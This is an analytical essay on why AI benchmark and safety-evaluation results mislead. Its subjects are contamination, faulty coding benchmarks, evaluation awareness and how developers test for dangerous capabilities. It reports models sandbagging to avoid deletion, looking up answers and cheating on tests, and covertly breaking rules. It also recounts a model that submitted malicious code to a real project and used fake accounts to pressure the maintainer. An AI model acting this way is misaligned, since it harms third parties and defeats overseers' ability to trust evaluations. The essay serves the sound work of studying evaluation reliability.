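Some newer models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, the worst by about 8%, and the Phi and Mistral families did so at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no gap, and even Phi-2, which dropped 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues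 doubt that Mistral removed test problems from the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a capable model learns to do arithmetic whether or not it has seen the test.

A rebuilt test is expensive to make, and *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) notes that it can leak too. Scale AI did not publish GSM1k at first, but it had to send questions to other companies to test their models, so it held back a few in case the rest leaked.

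GSM1k also wouldn't reveal that a model had trained on a million invented problems in the style of GSM8k, because the model would do well on both tests. The gains on unseen MuSR problems show how this could happen. The more closely a new test copies the old one, the worse it is at detecting this kind of training. A test with a different design can detect it, but then it's harder to be sure that the two tests are equally difficult.

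MaxxBench, a newer test, makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks, for example by requiring file names in lower case. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. A competent programmer should be able to handle such changes easily, so a plausible explanation for the lower scores is that the models were over-familiar with the original tasks. Some of the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

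The same researchers recalculated the base models' scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last of the four models. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have answered some of the leaked questions anyway.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench (2023) tests whether a model can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. Some of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

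By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports that 59.4% of these tasks were flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining flawed tasks had other faults.

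The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It comes to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, so the best models had little room left to improve.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the real fix and had 15 turns to draw out details, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

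All three models had memorized some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint, Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini reproduced a fix from little more than the task's identification number. These examples show that the models' training data included parts of the test, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

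OpenAI's audit looked at tasks that a model often failed, so it was better suited to finding faults that lowered scores. Tests that accept wrong answers are more likely to turn up among the tasks that models pass, which a developer has less reason to investigate than failures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a search for such tests, in which researchers strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes, and the scores of the top five coding agents fell by an average of 14.56 points.

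### SWE-bench Pro

In the same February announcement, OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built with longer and more realistic tasks. In its questioning, OpenAI had found less contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit it too.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one several times, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall and withdraws the recommendation. It also warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, because OpenAI uses capability results to make safety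 decisions.

Most of the faults made it harder for a correct fix to pass, because the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. The main exception was tests that checked too little, which the agents identified as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Leaving those tasks out of the count, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark was unfair to the model. A model that failed the unfair tasks and passed all the others would score 75% to 77%. If the audits are right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the unfair tasks by guessing, remembering or looking up what the tests required.

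There is direct evidence of a model looking up answers during a test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an investigation by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. An AI auditor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web but sometimes from the project's history, which was still in the test environment. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes it less likely that the company designed the study to flatter its product.

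Opus had apparently retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do so, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. As with GSM1k, a contaminated score can exaggerate a real skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from project histories.

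OpenAI deserves credit for exposing faults in a benchmark that it had curated itself, although the benchmark's strict tests also made OpenAI's models look worse than they were. Scale AI's independence from OpenAI did not guarantee a sound replacement. Both benchmarks took tasks from the history of software projects and relied on tests that programmers had written to check one particular fix. Like Knight and Leveson's programmers, the two companies worked separately and had some of the same problems. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new benchmarks for testing models.

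In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, any requirements the tests assume but don't state, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. This would help no matter who built the test, because users could see its faults without waiting for a developer to choose to look for them.

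### Faulty tasks and harder tasks

A broken task can give a misleading score even if no model has seen it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert review of six physics benchmarks, all of which had problems such as wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the corrected questions from each benchmark at least once in four attempts. The original scores substantially understated what leading models could do. The same faults in a test of dangerous skills would make a model look safer than it is, and removing leaked questions from the training data would not fix them.

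Differences in difficulty between tests can also look like contamination. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE, a newer coding test. VentureBeat suggested that some models had scored too well on easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks. But a weak model can also score zero because a test is too hard for it.

An unfamiliar format can also lower scores sharply. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure languages, one of which consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. This doesn't show that the models had memorised the Python answers, since a good human programmer would also struggle to write a program using only those characters. The timed trials with people make the GSM1k result more convincing than a simple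 drop between two tests.

### Whether contamination overstates danger or safety

Contamination usually raises scores. When a test measures a dangerous skill, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, as OpenAI suspected of GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench result. The model looks safer than it is when the test measures refusals or honesty. Angulo and colleagues note that contamination is endemic in cybersecurity, where a test built from published flaws is contaminated from the start.

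In the earlier example, safe systems always pass the test and unsafe ones pass 10% of the time. Suppose the test measures refusals, and there is a 50% chance that the training data included enough similar prompts for any model to pass. An unsafe model would then pass 55% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 10 to 1.8. A reader who was 50% confident that the system was safe should be 65% confident after a pass, rather than 91%. As with a coverage gap, repeating the test adds little evidence.

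Now suppose the test measures a dangerous skill, so that a pass is a low score, and there is a 50% chance that leaked answers give any model a high score. Safe models now get a low score 50% of the time and unsafe ones 5%. The likelihood ratio of a low score is still 10, so a low score is as strong evidence of safety as before. A high score used to prove that the model was unsafe, but now it is only 1.9 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Contamination here causes false alarms, which may lead a developer to delay a harmless model or regulators to stop taking high scores seriously.

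A high score on a dangerous-skill test can reflect a real risk even when it comes from memory. A model that remembers how to exploit a published flaw can help someone attack any computer whose owner hasn't installed the update. The score is misleading only if people take it as evidence that the model can discover new flaws. Training can also lower a dangerous-skill score. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions very like those in the test, the model may score reassuringly low while still helping people who ask in a different way.

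The evidence on contaminated safety benchmarks is thin. None of the 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measures refusals or honesty, and Spiesberger and colleagues studied reasoning and coding. The most relevant result comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which covers ten guardrail models, used to screen conversations for harmful content, from seven organisations. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. The new prompts might also have been harder or different in style. Telling these explanations apart would require a safety test built like Scale AI's GSM1k, with new prompts matched to the old ones for difficulty.

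## Models that recognise a test

Newly written prompts can remove contamination from a safety test, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change the model's behaviour. A model can recognise a test it has never seen before from cues in the situation. Evaluation awareness differs from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

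O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways that a model can look safer than it is when it recognises a test. If the test measures a dangerous skill, the model may hide the skill. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note warning that high-scoring models would face deletion. o3 worked out the right answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. If the test measures conduct, such as whether a model lies or resists shutdown, the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

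### What gives a test away

The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an experiment in which models had to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The score is the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini and people both did better on agent tasks than on chats, because details such as folder structures and system settings gave more clues.

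Training seems to make models more likely to notice that they are being tested. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios that it called "very similar to ones we used in training", and the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. o3 and o4-mini also mentioned tests more often, both after training against deception and after ordinary reinforcement learning to improve their abilities. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 behaved deceptively on reworded versions of some published test prompts but not on the originals, and concluded that training had fitted the model too closely to the original prompts.

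These findings show that models mention tests more often as training proceeds, including on scenarios like those in their training, but not that this similarity caused the increase. Ordinary training had the same effect on o3, and a more capable model may be better at spotting anything artificial.

Models may also recognise a test more easily when one company builds both the training and the test environments, though this is a conjecture. It is plausible because engineers who reuse code may also carry over file layouts, invented company names and styles of temptation. A developer could check by measuring test awareness throughout training on its own scenarios and on an outsider's. If awareness rose much faster on the developer's own scenarios, that would support the conjecture.

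### How often models notice

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by making it understand that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related task. In 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, which is a test of its conduct. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples, which suggests that the warning about high scores made the model suspect a test.

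A model that recognises a test for sandbagging has a reason to answer correctly, so the near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. But GPT-5.5 also answered correctly in the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion. Those samples are better evidence, unless the model recognised the test without writing that it had.

Models sometimes recognise a test without writing this down. O'Brien cites tests by UK AISI, a government institute, in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

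The highest figure comes from a UK AISI test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a more recent Anthropic model. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Anthropic reported 43% for the model in its November system card, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

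The two figures measure different things. UK AISI's figure counts any run in which the model raised the possibility of a test. For Anthropic's figure, an investigator reviewed transcripts of simulated conversations and tasks, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connected awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model. The share of transcripts with such a score was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, reports more signs of awareness than before, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

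### Whether noticing changes what they do

Researchers can test the effect of test awareness by editing a model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment with o3. When researchers removed speculation about a test, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

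A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the line may also have worked as a hint that someone objected to cheating.

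Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. The review describes a 2025 study by Xiong and colleagues, who rewrote test prompts to look more like messages from ordinary users. Deception fell by 25.49% on average and honesty rose by 12.63% in models including GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.1, so the original, test-like prompts had made the models look worse. A developer therefore needs to measure the direction of the effect as well as how often models recognise a test. cheema's main criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it contains little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

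Suppose, as a worst case, that an unsafe model always behaves well when it recognises a test. As in the earlier examples, it passes 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and a safe model passes every test. If the unsafe model recognises 43% of tests, a pass raises a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 67%. If it recognises 96%, a pass raises that confidence only to 51%.

Repeating the test would help if recognition varied randomly between runs. Even if the model recognised the test in 96% of runs, 100 runs would catch an unsafe model at least once 97% of the time. But the same clues are usually present in every run, so recognition is more likely to act as a coverage gap that repetition would not close.

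### The July 2026 incident

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

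In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise. AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute's researchers then replayed the incident without internet access to find out whether better information would have stopped the model (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue from there while another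 program imitated the websites it was using. They ran the replay 25 times for each number of additions they tried.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers questioned it separately, about four additions were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they kept all 16 additions and added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

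Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the person was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic found a similar tendency to dismiss evidence that the internet was real in separate incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software.

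The replay was a simulation, so the model could have had good reason to doubt the information. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it was so likely to recognise the simulation. They think this problem had little effect on the Mythos 5 results. In a larger set of simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 concluded in fewer than 10% of runs that the responses from its tools were fake, compared with 89% for GPT-6 Astra.

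A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in use because it thinks nobody is real, so the test would overstate the danger. The test could instead understate the danger if the model suspects that someone is judging its alignment and behaves better as a result. A developer could dismiss bad conduct in a simulation by arguing that the model thought nobody was real.

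The July incident is strong evidence against that argument, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person whom it had taken for a simulated one. OpenAI has also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation during real internal work, at a rate of 0.76%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has recognised a simulation. Such conduct is weaker evidence of how often the model would misbehave in use, but it shows that the model will do such things when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the people involved are not real.

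The larger set of scenarios shows that good and bad results carry different weight as evidence. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

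The 60% rate is clear evidence of a fault. The near-zero rates could reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both, and the institute could not tell which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation.

### Whether an outside builder helps

Tests built by an outside organisation are less likely to resemble the developer's training environments, and the developer can't train on them if they stay private. This should remove one possible cause of recognition, but the 96% figure came from a government institute's test, so using an outside builder is not enough to prevent recognition.

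Models can also learn to recognise outside evaluators. When Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model's reasoning mentioned Apollo and METR by name and described the scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps that tempt a model to misbehave. Apollo had not seen any model state more often that it was being tested. The model may have learned what such tests look like from evaluators' published methods, since developers train on text from the web.

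Outside evaluators also share tools with developers. UK AISI ran its 100 scenarios in its own version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic helped create, and used Claude Opus 5 to conduct the simulation. If Anthropic uses similar simulations in training, its newer models might recognise them more easily. There is no direct evidence of this, and it can't be the whole explanation, since an OpenAI model was the most likely to conclude that its tool results were fake.

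A convincing imitation of the internet is hard for anyone to build, because it involves thousands of details and a model can recognise the test from a single mistake. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could check whether a website's security certificate passed real cryptographic tests.

### Tests built from real use

According to the review, small changes to a chat prompt, such as adding typing mistakes or a remark like "my teacher sent me this", greatly reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. Agents' tasks take more work to disguise, because the builder also has to make the files, tools and system settings look real.

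OpenAI has built tests from real user traffic, after removing details that could identify the users. According to the review, models could barely distinguish these tests from ordinary use. Real requests contain the unfinished sentences, odd file names and changes of mind that test writers tend to leave out.

Developers are in the best position to build such tests because they already have the traffic. Outside evaluators have no comparable user base, and developers can't simply hand over customers' conversations, because removing names may not hide who wrote them. Developers also receive new traffic every day, so they can replace a test before models become familiar with the material.

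Real traffic offers few chances to test for rare dangers. If one request in 10,000 gives a model an opportunity to cause serious harm, a test with 20,000 requests will contain about two. A developer can add more, but then it is inventing scenarios again. With agents, the tester also can't let a new model act on a customer's real files or bank account, so the tester has to simulate their responses, and the model may notice.

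The benefit may also disappear if developers train on these tests. The review cites Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt, who argue that developers should train on tests of misconduct only if they can show that most of the improvement is genuine, which would be hard. Without that restriction, a model could learn to recognise the more realistic tests too.

Outsiders could detect some of this with deeper access to models, but tests built from traffic would still depend on which traffic the developer chose. If OpenAI drew only on its coding agent's sessions, for example, it would miss what happens when people use the same model for laboratory work. Even a random sample would leave out customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI from using their data, and those customers' work may be the most sensitive.

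## Dangerous-capability tests run by the laboratories

Developers build dangerous-capability evaluations because ordinary requests seldom give a model a chance to cause a catastrophe. These evaluations test whether a model could give serious help with a catastrophic act, such as making a new pathogen, or carry one out by itself. The results help developers decide which safeguards to add and whether to release the model.

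### From a threat to a verdict

OpenAI's biological assessment of GPT-6 Astra starts by defining two levels of harm. A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical.

OpenAI thinks novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, so its four tests for the High level cover laboratory work. SecureBio wrote one. OpenAI adapted another from a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse, built a third with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and had scientists write the fourth from procedures they had used themselves. The thresholds come from human scores. On SecureBio's 322 virology questions, for example, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the threshold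 at 31%, roughly what the best fifth of them achieved, and Astra scored 55.78%. With refusals counted as successes, Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI kept its High safeguards as a precaution.

The Critical level is harder to test, because no one can ask experts to design new pathogens and see how many succeed. OpenAI hypothesises that the main bottlenecks include having the idea for a new threat and designing the pathogen. It tests the design step with four proxy tasks, in which a model predicts the results of completed laboratory experiments. Three of the tasks use unpublished results, so Astra could not have memorised the answers.

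| What the model predicts | Source of the data or test | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | Dyno Therapeutics | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | Velocity Bio | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | An academic collaborator | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves | Scientific collaborators | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

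In the gene-therapy task, OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 variants with their results and had it rank another 1,100. In the coronavirus task, Astra had to predict how well three newly found bat viruses enter cells through 35 mammals' versions of the same receptor. OpenAI gave the model tools such as a Python environment and, for the evolution task, specialised biology models. It also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Astra missed all four thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it did not have to treat the model as Critical. After an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

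Outsiders therefore supplied most of the data for this assessment and advised on three of the thresholds. But OpenAI chose the bottleneck, turned the data into tasks and set the thresholds, which it calls preliminary and expects to change. These thresholds depend more on OpenAI's judgement than the High thresholds do, because no group of human experts has provided a baseline for comparison.

Reaching the verdict from these scores also requires assuming that designing the pathogen is essential and that only the model could do it. In that case, a model that can't design one is not Critical, however good it is at everything else. But an expert might already have a design, or get one from specialised software, and need the model for a different part of the work. None of the four tasks measures whether a model can come up with the idea for a new threat.

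OpenAI has a good argument for testing whether a model can predict how a small change affects a well-studied protein. This task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably can't do the design either. A failure is more informative when the proxy is easier than the real task, provided that the testers got the model to do its best.

### What a failure shows

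A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards needs its model to score low on these tests, but a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Breaking into a well-protected browser proves that a model can do it, whereas a failure shows only that the model did not manage it with the prompts, tools and budget used in the test. Someone else may get more out of the same model a month later.

A company that wants to top a coding leaderboard will tune its harness, allow plenty of time and look into every failure. A developer testing for dangerous skills is tempted to do too little of this work. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation, where a test fails to bring out everything a model can do, "a measurement failure".

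A developer's tests can understate a model's dangerous capabilities without any intention to mislead. Suppose a fault in the test harness cuts off a model's answers after a few pages. An engineer will probably find the fault the same day if it lowers a coding score that the marketing department wants to publish. But if it lowers the score on a weapons test a week before the release, the result looks like good news and nobody has an urgent reason to investigate.

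A test that OpenAI has now retired shows how hard a low score can be to interpret. Each problem presented five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but OpenAI did not tell the model how many would. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0% against a threshold of 30%, so refusals don't explain the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, had scored 7.6%. If picking out the one binder earned full credit, a model that named a single candidate at random would score about 20%. Astra's zero therefore probably reflects how it approached the question, perhaps by naming several candidates or none, more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI also found in the transcripts that some earlier versions of the model had worked out that there was only one binder, because a label in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true".

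Tests can also miss rare successes. A model that succeeds at an attack 1% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row 90% of the time, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. This matters most in hacking, where attempts are cheap and the attacker can easily tell which one worked. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. In biology, a 1% success rate is less useful to an attacker, who might have to check each attempt in a laboratory.

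Developers are more tempted to test some capabilities weakly than others. They sell models that write software and find security flaws, so they have already built good harnesses for this work and have commercial reasons to know how well their models do it. OpenAI, for example, corrected an outside hacking benchmark whose public grader capped scores, and shared the fix with the benchmark's maintainer. Hardly any customers pay for skill at designing pathogens, so developers have less reason to find out how good their models are at it.

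### How much the set-up changes the result

Testers limit a model's effort mostly by limiting tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. In the UK AISI hacking exercises that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million, so that result was not an upper limit. AISI reports that in another set of its tests, models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

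The Decoder reports that across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks from AISI, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. One simulated attack on a company network takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it. A fixed limit therefore makes testers underestimate models first on the longest tasks, which are probably the most like a real attack.

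Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites, which take people up to 12 hours, even though the models were limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this limit and its simple harness understate what models can do. It keeps them because it wants to compare models under the same conditions, and because without the limit the models do so well that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. This is sensible for comparing models, but it is a mistake for a developer to use the resulting figure to argue that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

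Developers make similar choices. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 had to predict and design RNA sequences. It got two hours, a specialised chip and a million tokens, which cost about $50 at the price of Fable 5.1, its public counterpart. The human participants had two to three hours, and such specialists earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. A fairer comparison might have given the model several times as many tokens, or at least shown whether more tokens would have raised its score.

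The model version may also matter. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the version AISI had tested earlier. This is weak evidence that the later version was better, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But it shows why anyone making a safety claim needs to specify which version was tested.

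Scoring can make an even larger difference than the budget. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Leaving out successes achieved by cheating roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

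Counting cheats as failures is right for measuring how much honest work a model can do, but in a safety claim it can make the model seem less dangerous than it is. A model that gets its answer by breaking into the scoring system hasn't done the task, but it has shown some skill at breaking into systems. A developer should record that skill separately instead of deleting the run.

These estimates are rough even without any dispute over cheating. In 2025 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. A developer that sets a threshold in hours should leave a wide margin.

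### Developer and outside results for the same model

If developers' tests were routinely weak, outside testers should find more dangerous capabilities in the same models than the developers did. Only a few direct comparisons exist, and they don't show a consistent pattern.

The closest match is in virology. SecureBio ran its own questions on a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8%, excluding refusals. OpenAI's score was 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.11% with refusals counted as right, which implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding those gives OpenAI a score of about 60%. The remaining gap of two or three points could easily come from chance or from a difference between versions. The similar scores are good evidence that OpenAI ran the test competently and reported the result accurately. They are not evidence about what the questions leave out, because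 both organisations used the same ones.

The two organisations also broadly agreed about the previous model. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating in biology, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the model as highly capable on all of its biology benchmarks. SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's content filters switched off, which makes it less likely that the results understated the model's capabilities.

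Results differ more when outside testers use different tasks. On OpenAI's gene-therapy test, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, which suggests no progress in biological design. But in SecureBio's design task, the two versions of Astra were the first models to produce workable protein designs within the limits on time and computing. When SecureBio asked models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance and Sol reached 69%. SecureBio found no improvement on some other tests, and on one Astra scored 61.6% against Sol's 67.6%. These results do not contradict OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is not Critical in biology, but a reader who saw only the gene-therapy result would have thought that Astra was no better at design than Sol.

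OpenAI found more danger in Astra's cybersecurity abilities than Irregular, an outside security firm, did. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with access to the web and up to 64 subagents (extra copies of the model working on parts of the problem). The experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra eventually broke into both targets. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest suite, up from 34 for Sol, but none of the seven in the top category.

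The targets were different, so one result doesn't refute the other. Most likely, either OpenAI gave the model more time and more help from tools, or Irregular's hardest targets were harder. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have used Irregular's result as an excuse. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems or a new kind of attack carried out from start to finish, so two impressive break-ins leave some room for argument. Despite this doubt, OpenAI chose the higher rating.

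In assessing automated AI research, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below the level of its human engineers, and stated that METR's outside tests were consistent with this. METR later got much more access, including a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

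METR did not necessarily reverse its view, since a model can be worse than a human engineer and still cross an early-warning threshold, and Anthropic had changed that threshold in its August report. The episode is still a reason for caution about short outside tests, because a developer can truthfully report that an outsider's results were consistent with its own even when the outsider has not seen the evidence that would make it hesitate.

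### METR's reviews of Anthropic

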